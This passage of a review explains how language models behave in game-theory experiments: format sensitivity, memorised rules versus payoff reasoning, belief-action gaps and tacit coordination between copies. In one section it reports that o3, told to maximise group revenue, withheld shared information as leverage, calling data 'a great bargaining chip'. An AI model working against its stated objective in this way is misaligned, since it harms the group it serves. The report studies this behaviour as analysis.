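| Layout of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98 per cent of the time when its persona was written as a paragraph and 23 per cent when it was written as a list. A researcher who tried only one format would have reported that the model was either very cooperative or rather uncooperative. DeepSeek V3.2 changed much less, so one model's results do not reliably predict another's. Some of the smaller gaps, including both of Gemini's gaps below 36 points, were not statistically significant.

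The 75-point gap, however, overstates how much the layout affects a single player. Against four fixed programs, such as tit-for-tat and one that always cooperates, the same change of persona moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points. The effect is probably larger between two copies because a defection by one gives the other a reason to defect, so a small shift toward or away from cooperation grows over ten rounds. Claude and Gemini also changed more against copies of themselves than against the fixed programs, while DeepSeek changed less.

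Some of the effects against fixed programs are still extreme. In an earlier paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 against the program that always cooperates. GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round when its persona was in a table than when it was in a paragraph. Against this opponent, a player earns 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating, so 2 points is the largest possible gap. GPT-5.2 must have defected in almost every round with the table and cooperated in almost every round with the paragraph.

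Ye and colleagues accept that all research is sensitive to details, including experiments with people, but point out that other fields routinely check for this, for example by repeating an analysis under many reasonable assumptions. They propose that researchers state in advance which changes their claim should hold under, test those changes on several models, and narrow the claim if it does not hold. Under that rule, "GPT-5.2 cooperates" would have to become something like "GPT-5.2 cooperates when its persona is a paragraph".

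### Games in which the familiar answer loses

The clearest payoff-changing variant in SILICA uses the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to divide 100 points, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects. In the usual version, both get nothing if the responder rejects, so a responder who wants points should accept any offer. In Bin Tareaf's variant, the responder gets 40 points for rejecting, so the best policy is to reject offers below 40 and accept offers above 40.

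In the first design, each model responded to its own offers, and seven of the nine models compared never made themselves an offer between 30 and 40 points. Only offers in that range could show whether a model was following the payoffs or a remembered rule. People usually reject offers below about a third of the total, so a model that had memorised their behaviour would also reject an offer of 20 and accept one of 45. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every model a fixed set of offers (10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50), each of them twenty times.

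R1-Distill, the only one of the twelve models with special training in reasoning, was also the only one to put its threshold in the right place. It rejected offers from 10 to 37 more than 95 per cent of the time and accepted 40 and above. Two models' thresholds moved part of the way, including Qwen3-14B's, which rose from 25 in the usual game to 33 in the variant. Two others moved in the wrong direction, and three models had no clear threshold in the variant.

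Qwen3-8B was one of those three. It accepted all 540 offers it received across the two versions, even when it could have had 40 points instead of 10. In the usual game, this looks like perfect economic reasoning, and it would also earn a perfect 1 on the robustness score. Only the variant shows that the model's choices didn't depend on the payoffs.

Qwen3-32B is harder to judge. It had no threshold in the usual game, but in the variant it rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37. Bin Tareaf takes this as a memorised boundary, because it matches the human threshold of about a third and not the new payoffs. That may be right, but something in the new version did make the model start rejecting low offers, and its mistakes were cheap. If each of the nine offers is equally common, these policies lose the following amounts compared with the best one:

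| Responder when rejection pays 40 | Offers rejected | Average loss per game |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 10 to 37 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10 to 30 | 1.1 points |
| A program that always rejects | all | 1.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 9.4 points |

A tester could find out more by changing the payment for rejection. If the payment rose to 60 and Qwen3-32B still accepted 33, the model would be relying on a fixed threshold. If the threshold rose too, the model would be following the payoffs, though imprecisely.

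The table also shows that a model can pass a payoff-changing variant by habit. The program that always rejects loses little, because rejecting is right for six of the nine offers and makes no difference for a seventh. Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5 rejected almost every offer in the usual game, where this is the worst possible policy, so a good score in the variant would not be evidence that they respond to the payoffs. For this reason, Bin Tareaf reports how the threshold moves between the two versions and warns against relying on the share of correct choices.

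*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to measure how large a mistake is, as well as whether one occurred. If a fine on defection in the first section's Prisoner's Dilemma rises from 1.99 to 2.01 points, the best reply to a cooperator changes from defecting to cooperating, but a player who misses the change loses only a hundredth of a point. The paper includes a proof that the amount a player could gain by switching changes by at most twice as much as the payoffs do, whereas the output of a method that picks out an equilibrium can jump suddenly. A payoff-changing variant should therefore move the payoffs well past the point where the best answer changes.

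SILICA's variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma makes cooperation the dominant action in every round, so defecting loses points even in the last round. Qwen3-32B never defected in rounds one to nine, but it defected in 32 per cent of last rounds. Three of the ten models in this comparison defected at the end without any incentive to do so.

This looks much more like recall than calculation. Qwen3-32B seems to have applied the familiar advice to defect in the last round without checking whether defecting still gave a higher payoff. But avoiding this mistake is only weak evidence that the seven models that did so used the payoffs. Five of SILICA's twelve models had cooperated in every round of the ordinary game, and a model that always cooperates passes the variant without using the payoffs at all. To test such a model, we need a variant in which cooperating is the mistake, such as Deadlock.

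*Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence of recall by testing a different variant, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs flipped. GPT-4o never defected in the original game. In the flipped game, it defected 70 per cent of the time when it answered directly but only 35 per cent when it wrote out its reasoning first. The written reasoning helps explain the lower rate. GPT-4o identified the game without being given its name and got some of the new payoffs right, but then used the outcomes of the famous story, in which a lone defector goes free and the lone cooperator gets the longest sentence. Mistral-Nemo, a smaller model, hardly changed its choices and still treated cooperation as best.

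Written reasoning apparently gave GPT-4o more opportunity to recall the wrong game. R1-Distill, which was trained to reason, did better than every other model in SILICA's Ultimatum Game. These results are compatible, because asking an ordinary model to explain itself is different from training a model to reason. But each result comes from a single model, so they don't show whether reasoning helps in general.

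*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) compares ten leading models' offers in the Ultimatum Game, where the other player can refuse, with their offers in the Dictator Game, where the other player has to take whatever is offered. A proposer who wants points has a reason to offer more in the Ultimatum Game, but only five of the ten models did. The other five may have ignored the difference between the games, but a proposer who believes in equal shares could understand it and still offer half in both.

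### What stronger models do

SILICA's models are small, and only one was specially trained to reason. Some of the Qwen3 models can deliberate before they answer, but Bin Tareaf switched this off. Bin Tareaf says the results don't establish how frontier models behave. The results therefore don't show that only one language model in twelve can follow a payoff.

The stronger models in earlier sections did considerably better on the second half of the test. Gemini 2.5 Flash adapted to the chance of another round, most of the models in CoopEval adapted to contracts and mediators, and Claude 4.5 Opus adapted to the bare payoff tables that Cobben and colleagues gave it. A player who always ignored the payoffs could not have produced any of these results.

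The same generation of models does badly on the first half. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated in nearly all of the Prisoner's Dilemmas presented as stories and in none of those presented as bare tables, and GPT-5.2's cooperation depended on whether its persona was written as a paragraph or a list. These models are therefore sensitive to both payoffs and wording. GPT-4 was also sensitive to both in 2023, when it distinguished between games set in a business meeting but not between the same games set among friends.

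Models released since then may be less sensitive to layout, and training can help. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* describes models that were rewarded during training for choosing strategies close to equilibrium. After training, reordering the options, adding a constant to every payoff or rescaling all the payoffs hardly changed their choices, and the skill carried over to games of other sizes. This shows that a language model can learn to follow the numbers in a table, but a general-purpose model may still not do so when the same numbers appear in a story about two friends.

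### When a story is a good reason to choose differently

People also cooperate more in some stories than in others, as a later section describes, and we don't usually conclude that they can't understand the game. Their reaction can be sensible, because a story about old friends gives them information about the other player that a table of payoffs doesn't.

This defence explains more in some games than in others. In the Stag Hunt, hunting stag is better only if your partner is likely enough to do the same, and a friend may well be more reliable than a rival executive. LLaMa-2's rise from 57 to 100 per cent cooperation could therefore be a reasonable response to information about its partner.

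The same information shouldn't change the choice of a player who wants points in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting scores more whatever the other player does. In Chicken, it is a reason to defect, because the best reply to a friend who will probably swerve is to drive straight on. Yet GPT-4's cooperation rose from 0 to 99 per cent in both games, so it can't have been using the friendship story only to predict the other player's move and then choosing the best reply.

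Perhaps the story changed what GPT-4 was trying to achieve. Suppose a player values each of a friend's points at w times one of its own, and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the friend cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5. If the friend defects, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w. When w is above 2/3, cooperating is better in both cases, so the player no longer faces a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the points in the table are the same.

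This explanation would require GPT-4 to have set aside Lorè and Heydari's instruction to maximise its gains. Even then, concern for the friend's points wouldn't explain what it did in Chicken. Mutual cooperation there gave each player 5 points, while a lone defector got 10. A player who valued both players' points equally would still have defected against a friend they expected to cooperate, because that gives the pair a higher total.

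In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 explained its choice in terms of trust. It wrote that the friends would face this choice only once, with no later chance to put things right, so cooperating was the best way to show their shared values. Many people would agree, but GPT-4 might equally have learned that friends cooperate in stories and produced an explanation to fit.

A tester could separate these possibilities by having the friends play Deadlock, with payoffs of T = 4, P = 3, R = 1 and S = 0. Whatever one friend does, the other raises both their own payoff and the pair's total by defecting, so a loyal friend who had read the payoffs would defect. A model that cooperated anyway would probably be reacting to the word "friend". The tester could also add the other player's chance of cooperating to both the business story and the friendship story, using the same figure in each. If the story mattered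 only because it helped the model predict its partner, the model should then cooperate equally often in both.

None of these defences covers a change of layout. A persona gives the same information about the player's goals in bullet points as in a paragraph, and neither version describes the opponent. The order of the options can help two players pick the same one, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it gives no reason to cooperate or defect. When swapping two lines cuts a model's cooperation rate by 58 points, we can't use either rate to judge how well it understands the dilemma.

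## Does a model's choice show what it understands?

Suppose a model makes the same choice however the prompt is laid out. That choice is still the product of several things:

- **Understanding:** what the model knows about the structure of the game and the likely behaviour of the other player.
- **Disposition:** what the model tends to choose, for example because it favours its own points, the group's total or fairness.
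- **Execution:** whether the model turns its decision into the right move, by comparing the right numbers, giving the letter it meant to give or answering a message in time.

When a model cooperates in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the results don't show why. The model may wrongly believe that cooperating earns more. It may also know that defecting earns more but prefer the fairer result, or decide to defect and then print the wrong letter.

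Errors in understanding, disposition and execution also add up. If a model gets each of the three right 90 per cent of the time, independently, and any error leads to the wrong move, it will play the best move in 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, of games. A model with a suitable disposition and perfect execution that understood only 73 per cent of the games would get the same score.

### A correct prediction that goes unused

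In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played ten rounds of Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both players want to match but prefer different options. Its partner was a program that alternated between the two options, starting with GPT-4's favourite. People who play this game repeatedly often take turns like this. GPT-4 kept choosing its favourite, so the two players failed to match every second round.

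With the payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 used earlier for this game, a player whose partner alternates earns 5 × 2 = 10 points over ten rounds by always choosing the favourite, and 5 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 15 by alternating in step with the partner. Because GPT-4 kept choosing its favourite, both players earned fewer points than they would have by alternating together.

Akata and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4 had missed the pattern. It correctly predicted its partner's next move from round five onward, and from round three when it observed the game from outside. When they had it make a prediction before each choice, it began to alternate in round six.

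It seems that GPT-4 could work out its partner's alternating pattern when asked for a prediction, but didn't do so when asked only for a choice. The experimenters allowed just one token per answer, which left no room for written reasoning, and the prediction may have supplied the missing step. It seems less likely that GPT-4 understood its partner and was holding out for its favourite option. Holding out can be sensible against someone who might give in, but GPT-4 predicted that this partner would keep alternating. A firm preference also wouldn't explain why asking for a prediction changed its play.

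If understanding means acting well, GPT-4 didn't understand how to coordinate here. It partly understood by this report's working account, because it could say what its partner would do but didn't use that knowledge. GPT-4 Turbo showed a similar gap in CoordinationQA between describing a situation and choosing the next action.

GPT-4 was just as rigid in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but its rigidity is harder to fault there. After a single defection it never cooperated again, even though its partner cooperated in every later round. When told in advance that the partner would behave this way, GPT-4 defected throughout, which earns the most points against such a partner. When told instead that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it went back to cooperating in round three. It could evidently forgive a defection, so its refusal to do so in the original game may have come from understanding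 that game quite well.

### From belief to action

Asking for a prediction shows what a model can work out, but not what information it has available when it chooses. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, looked for this information inside three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In one set of experiments, the models played repeated games with two options and random payoffs between 0 and 10. The opponent chose each option with a fixed probability that the model didn't know. The experiment had three steps:

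1. Record the numbers inside the model (its activations) just before it answers.
2. Train a linear probe, which is a simple weighted sum of those numbers, to estimate the opponent's probabilities, and test it on new games.
3. Work out which option would earn more if the estimate were correct, and compare the payoff from that option with the payoff from the model's own play.

Llama scored about 34 on a scale where random choices score 0 and the best possible play scores 100. Always choosing the best reply to the probe's estimate would have scored about 98. Across the three models, this best reply beat the model's own play in about 95 per cent of games. That figure counts even tiny improvements, because it compares the best reply with a model's full set of probabilities for the two options. But Sobotka and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they considered only the model's most likely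 choice.

Calling this a belief-action gap suggests that the models had a good belief about the opponent and failed to act on it. Part of the problem may be that the "belief" is little more than a count of past moves. The opponent's probabilities are close to the share of past rounds in which it chose each option, and a linear predictor trained directly on the information in the prompt was almost as accurate as the probe.

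Many of these games also don't require a belief about what the opponent will do. Because the payoffs are random, the option that is better against the opponent's first option has an even chance of also being better against the second. About half of all games therefore have a dominant option, one that is better whatever the opponent does. A model that found every dominant option and guessed in the remaining games would cover more than half the distance from random to best play. Llama covered about a third, so it was probably missing dominant options as well as misusing beliefs.

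The letters used as labels were another cause. The models often gave the best reply to the decoded belief a probability above 0.9 when it was option A, but much less when it was option B. After the experimenters swapped the labels, the models still preferred the letter A rather than whichever option came first. This is a failure of execution that a benchmark would record as a strategic mistake.

The same experiments suggest that the remedy used with GPT-4 may not work widely. When Sobotka and colleagues wrote the decoded belief into the prompt, the models' choices changed a lot but their payoffs didn't consistently improve. The difference may lie in the games. In Battle of the Sexes, if you know that your partner will choose football next, you should obviously choose football too, but knowing that an opponent chooses A 63 per cent of the time still leaves you to combine that figure with four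 payoffs.

Newer models do better, though not in every case. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap largely closed in games with two options but reopened in games with three.

### When the right belief matters

Some models write out their reasoning before they choose, so an experimenter can follow how the belief and the choice develop. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, did this with a fairly small reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The model played 250 repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas of 30 rounds each, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt gave the chance of another round as 70 per cent and showed the last ten rounds.

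The opponent was one of five programs. The experimenters cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked two multiple-choice questions, one about the type of opponent and one about the next move. The table compares the answers before any reasoning with those at the end:

| Opponent | Identified correctly, before → after | Probability of the best move, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% → 88% | 27% → 83% |
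| Always defects | 91% → 96% | 34% → 94% |
| Random | 0% → 26% | 32% → 87% |
| Grim Trigger | 10% → 21% | 41% → 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% → 51% | 71% → 35% |

Reasoning appears to have helped against four of the five opponents. But the model usually made the best move against Random and Grim Trigger even though it rarely identified them. Defecting is the best move against Random, a player who always cooperates, and a player who always defects. It is also the best move against Grim Trigger once that program has begun to punish. A program that always defected would therefore make the best move in every round against those three opponents, and in every round but the first against Grim Trigger.

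Tit-for-tat is the opponent that best tests the model's understanding, because the best reply to it is to cooperate. Always cooperating earns 3/(1 − 0.7) = 10 points on average, and always defecting earns 5 + 0.7/(1 − 0.7) = 7.3. The model tended to cooperate when it ended its reasoning with the right belief about this opponent. Almost half the time, though, it ended with the wrong belief, and in about 95 per cent of those cases it had reached the right belief earlier in its reasoning and then abandoned it.

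The model's mistake is partly understandable. It could see only ten rounds, all of mutual defection, and in those rounds a tit-for-tat player looks exactly like one that always defects. However, it could have tested its opponent by cooperating twice in a row, since tit-for-tat would respond to the first cooperation by cooperating in the second round. Against a player who always defects, this test loses 1 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.7 points on average. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating from then on earns 0.7 × 10 = 7 points, compared with 1/(1 − 0.7) = 3.3 for continuing to defect. The test is therefore worth trying if the chance of facing tit-for-tat is at least about one in three. A player who understands repeated games should know that its own defections may be why its opponent looks hostile.

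A more accurate belief about its opponent can also make a model less cooperative. In one game against the program that always cooperates, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. A benchmark based on cooperation rates would record this as a decline, although defecting was the best reply to this opponent.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also removed sentences from the reasoning one at a time and measured how the model's predictions for later sentences changed. This is close to an experiment that Payne and Alloui-Cros didn't run, which is to alter the reasoning and see whether the move changes. Some sentences had a large effect on later ones, and beliefs usually settled before choices did. These results support the idea that the reasoning contributed to the decision, but the test measured the effect of removing a sentence on later sentences, not on the final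 move.

### Do reasoning models understand free-riding too well?

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones in a public goods game with sanctions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every player joined one of two groups, received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members.

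In one of the groups, players could then use another 20 tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment takes three from the recipient. According to the written description, only members of the sanctioning group receive the extra 20 tokens, but the published payoffs are consistent only if everyone does. In that case, each player gets 40 tokens if nobody contributes and 52 if everyone contributes everything, as long as nobody punishes.

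In a group of seven, each token contributed returns only 1.6/7 = 0.23 tokens to the contributor. If the other six contribute everything, a player who contributes nothing gains 20 − 20 × 0.23 = 15.4 tokens. If each of the other six then spends one token to punish that player, the player loses 18 tokens, which is more than the gain. Sanctions can therefore make contributing worthwhile, but only if other players are willing to pay for them.

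| Model | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 48.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 41.4 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 41.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 39.8 |
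| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 37.0 |

The five reasoning models, in the last five rows, all contributed less than the four ordinary models. But three of the five earned slightly more than one of the ordinary models, GPT-4o-mini. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini with high reasoning each come from a single run.

One of o1-mini's written reasons was that the group without sanctions had no way to enforce cooperation, so contributing nothing would maximise the model's own payoff. This is correct for a single round in that group. Ordinary models that contributed in the same situation may have understood the incentives less well, or given more weight to the group's interests.

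o1-mini usually chose the group without sanctions. In the human experiment on which this game is based, 93 per cent of players were in the group with sanctions by the final rounds. The models that increasingly defected were also more likely than the cooperative ones to give avoiding complexity as a reason for their decisions. This could mean that o1-mini understood free-riding within a round but not that the higher payoff required sanctions. Its copies earned slightly less than they would have if nobody had ever contributed or punished.

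The low payoff still doesn't prove a lack of understanding. Each o1-mini played with six copies of itself, and if the other six contribute little, a player who contributes more loses tokens and can't make the group cooperate alone. The experimenters also shuffled the players' names every round, so nobody could build a reputation, and the prompt didn't tell the models what goal to pursue. A model that valued its own tokens and expected the others to free-ride might understand the whole game and still do what o1-mini did.

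The high-reasoning version of o3-mini had a different problem. Its average contribution of 12.6 tokens would have produced a payoff of about 40 + 0.6 × 12.6 = 47.5 if nobody had punished anyone. It earned 37.0, so punishment apparently destroyed about ten tokens per player in each round. Its copies were willing to spend tokens to enforce cooperation but got little in return, so describing reasoning models simply as free-riders leaves out part of their behavior.

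A fairer test would put one copy of o1-mini in a group with six programs that always contribute and always punish free-riders, and clearly tell it to earn as many tokens as possible. If it kept contributing nothing and losing 18 tokens to punishment, it would be much more likely that it didn't understand sanctions. Results from newer models give some reason to doubt that reasoning itself prevents cooperation. In CoopEval, Gemini 3 Flash used contracts and mediators to cooperate about as well with reasoning as without it.

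### When helping is free

In a social dilemma, a model may refuse to cooperate because it has correctly inferred that it gains more by refusing. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed this explanation by letting agents help each other at no loss to themselves. Ten copies of a model spend 20 rounds completing tasks that each require four pieces of information. Other agents hold many of the pieces, and a public directory shows who has what. An agent that sends a piece keeps its own copy and pays nothing. The prompt instructs all the agents to maximise the group's total revenue.

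The best policy is to request every piece you need, send every piece that others request, and submit each task as soon as you can. A program following this policy completes about 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed 34, or 17 per cent of that, while the weaker o3-mini completed 103, or 50 per cent.

These totals don't show what went wrong. An agent might fail to ask for information, refuse to send it or forget to submit finished tasks. Yadav and colleagues therefore ran the experiment in three ways:

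1. The agents do everything themselves.
2. Software sends all the necessary requests, while the agents still decide whether to answer them. If performance stays low, bad requests can't be the main cause.
3. The agents make their own requests, and software answers every one truthfully. If performance rises sharply, the agents were able to ask and submit, so the missing answers must have held them back.

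The results, as percentages of the best policy's total, were very different across models:

| Model | Agents do everything | Software makes requests | Software answers requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did badly on their own, but for opposite reasons. Gemini readily sent information when software made the requests, so its weakness was in asking. Automating the requests made no real difference for o3, but automating the answers nearly solved the problem. A benchmark that reported only how the models did on their own would not show this difference.

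The private notes that o3 wrote before acting support the same conclusion. In about 39 per cent of them, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of data "a great bargaining chip". Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never used such language.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that models such as o3 fail to cooperate despite understanding the task. o3 was probably capable of the task, as they say, but judging by its notes, it may have misunderstood the situation. Bargaining makes sense when giving something away leaves the giver worse off. Here, holding information back only delayed the group's revenue, which o3 had instructions to maximise. It may have treated the game as a trade, much as GPT-4o treated a Prisoner's Dilemma with different payoffs as the familiar version.

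Two further experiments fit both explanations. Paying agents a small bonus for each piece they sent nearly tripled o3's output, to 100 tasks. Telling agents the best policy, without changing the payoffs, raised output by 83 per cent from the original level, to 63 tasks. The size of this second gain suggests that o3 had not already understood that sending information was best for the group, but the instructions might instead have overridden a disposition to bargain.

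The results for o3-mini show a limit of inferring unwillingness to help from a fall in output when software makes the requests. The model's output fell from 50 to 17 per cent, but it had answered about 95 per cent of requests when the agents did everything themselves, and only 0.1 per cent of its notes contained language about withholding. With automated requests, it also submitted only 61 per cent of the tasks it had the information to complete, down from 95 per cent, and unwillingness to share doesn't explain that drop.

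Perhaps the automated requests gave the model more messages than it could handle. If so, automating one side of the exchange made the other side harder, and the drop was partly a failure of execution. Even o3 submitted fewer than half of its finished tasks when working alone, so withholding may not be its only problem either.

### Choosing a second measurement

A useful second measurement changes one part of the decision and, as far as possible, nothing else. To check understanding, a tester can ask for a prediction in a separate session or ask what a fine would change. To check disposition, the tester can state the goal outright or remove the conflict of interest, as the information-sharing experiment did. To check execution, the tester can swap the labels or let software carry out one of the steps.

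The second measurement can also be another choice. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly cooperated when the game was likely to continue and almost never did when it wasn't. Together, these results rule out a fixed disposition to cooperate or defect, which neither result could do alone.

Good play is more informative than bad play, provided the tests vary enough that a simple habit would fail. To keep choosing well as the structure changes, a model has to pick up on the change, pursue a suitable goal and carry out its decision. A bad choice shows only that at least one of these steps failed. GPT-4o mini was instructed to maximise its score but kept cooperating in a game that would probably end after one round, so a lack of understanding is a reasonable guess. To confirm it, someone would have to ask GPT-4o mini which move earned more.

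## Do models coordinate by reasoning about each other or by shared habit?

Two people who can't talk to each other must each name a number from 1 to 100, and they win a prize only if they name the same one. If both chose at random, they would match once in a hundred tries on average. People do much better because many name 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point. Players converge on it because it stands out to all of them, even though matching on any number wins the same prize.

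Two copies of a language model might both answer 50 in a game that rewards them for picking the same number. Each may have reasoned that 50 would stand out to the other, or 50 may be the model's usual answer when asked for a number. The score is the same either way. To tell these explanations apart, we need games that reward players for giving different answers, or games that show each player different labels or the options in a different order.

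### Why differing is harder than matching

Suppose two players choose independently among K options, with the same probabilities p₁ to p_K. They match with probability p₁² + … + p_K², which equals 1 if both always choose the same option. The probability that they differ is at most 1 − 1/K, or one half with two options. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove this for any number of players in *Theory of Scene*.

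A shared habit therefore helps two copies match but hurts them when they need to differ. With two options, copies with a strong habit will differ less often than two people choosing by coin toss. To differ more often than that, they need something that sets them apart, such as a player number, and a shared understanding of how to use it.

Thinking harder about a partner may not help when the partner is a copy and the two need to make different choices. If each expects the other to go left, both will go right. Yuan and colleagues tested this with agents that had to collect coloured balls without communicating. In one version the agents had to choose different balls, and in the other they had to choose the same ball at the same moment. Agents that predicted each other's choices were right more than 90 per cent of the time when they had to choose the same ball, but only about 30 per cent of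 the time when they had to choose different ones.

Calling one agent "Leader" and the other "Follower" didn't solve the problem either. With randomness switched off, the pair never finished the dividing task, because neither name determines which ball an agent should take. Yuan and colleagues then told the agents to work out a division of labour from the scene and their roles. Across all versions of the task, the success rate was 99.6 per cent with this method and 71.1 per cent with prediction.

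### Matching without being asked

Another way to detect a habit is to ask the same question without mentioning a partner. An experiment published in 2010 did this with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Some picked an answer from a list, some guessed what another person would pick, and some tried to coordinate with another person.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) tests more than 20 models on the same 28 questions. The main analysis covers seven open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. The coordination score is the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1.

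The models agreed more than people did when asked only to pick an answer. Their lead shrank when they were asked to guess or coordinate. They stayed competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people clearly beat them on the Nottingham ones. Much of the models' agreement therefore didn't depend on being asked to agree. This suggests shared habit, although players who already agree also have less room to improve.

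More reasoning didn't help the models coordinate. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on its list, even though the experimenters had shuffled the options. Choosing the first option fails when the players' lists are in different orders.

The online post *Can LLMs Coordinate?* asked five leading reasoning models of 2025 to match each other on 75 short prompts. All five answered "7" for a number between 1 and 10, and "pond" for "a minor lake". GPT-5 did best, matching an average of 1.84 of the other four models per prompt. One commenter objected that this was "shared bias, not mutual reasoning". The author replied that Claude mentioned looking for a "Schelling point answer" in its written reasoning, although the prompt hadn't used the term.

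This is fair evidence that Claude understood what kind of game it was playing. The answer "pond" also supports the author's view, because it isn't the first thing most people would say for a minor lake. But the author agreed that the experiment needed a baseline in which the models give a short answer without trying to match anyone. Without that baseline, we can't tell how many of the matches came from reasoning.

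A model can also mention other players without working out what they will do. In a group guessing task in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), agents noted that the others might be changing their behaviour too, but did not predict how. The paper calls this "awareness of others, without actual modeling".

### Copies that have to differ

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in games that reward matching and games that reward differing. Each model played a single round against a copy of itself and was told so. The experimenters rotated the action labels. A score of 0 means the pair did as well as in the game's worst symmetric equilibrium, where both players use the same strategy. A score of 1 is the best possible joint result, and −1 is the worst.

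Most of the 11 open-weight models scored above 0 in games where both players gain by making the same choice, such as the Stag Hunt, with Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B reaching 0.7 to 0.9. The pattern reversed in anti-coordination games, where players gain by choosing different actions, and several models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5. In a simple version with two actions and one point each for differing, players who toss coins score 0, and a score of −0.5 means two copies of a model chose the same action three times out of four.

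Some open-weight models also did very badly in Battle of the Sexes. Gemma 4 e4B, for example, scored −0.88. This game also rewards matching, but if both copies follow the rule "choose my favourite", they choose different options.

The two commercial models did much better. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in anti-coordination. Two copies choosing with the same probabilities could not have scored that high, so the copies must have used some difference between them, probably that one was Player 1 and the other Player 2 in the payoff table. This is good evidence that they did more than act on the same first thought. The score could still come from a learned rule, such as "Player 1 takes the first option", but such a rule works only if each copy applies it to its own role.

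Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that models can partly exploit knowing that their partner is a copy. That may be true, but they told every model this, so their results don't show what the models would have done without that information.

Coordination was much worse in games between two teams of two or three agents each. With two actions, eight of the open-weight models fell below the equilibrium score in three of the six types of game, including the one that rewards coordination. With three actions, nearly all the models fell below it in nearly every type. Sinishaw and colleagues think agents find it harder to predict how several teammates will split their choices. They left out the two commercial models because of the cost, so we don't know whether stronger models would have the same trouble.

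### When a habit isn't shared

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) compared models that were told their partner was a copy of themselves with models that were not. In their game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off without losing points, or she can give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

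Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points. If Alice uses the light and Bob reads it correctly with probability q, they average 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10 points, so the light is better only if q is above 3/4. But the rules don't define whether "on" means cat or dog, so Alice should remove the wall unless she has good reason to think Bob shares her convention.

Many models used the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, recognized that neither meaning was better but still decided that "on" usually means cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural meaning was dog. Gemini's habit worked when it played with a copy of itself, because both players shared the habit, but failed with other models.

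GPT-5.2 did worse when it knew that its partner was a copy, although a model with a stable habit should do better. It removed the wall in about 75 per cent of cases without this information, but in only about 5 per cent with it. Instead, it turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the signal. It seems to have assumed that it and its copy shared a convention when it didn't have one.

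Some models also changed their choices when the experimenters changed the signals to a red light and a blue light or translated the game into German. Models that write their strategy as a program often rely on alphabetical order, which puts "cat" before "dog" in English but "Hund" (dog) before "Katze" (cat) in German. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but made some smaller models remove it less often.

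### Names on a shuffled list

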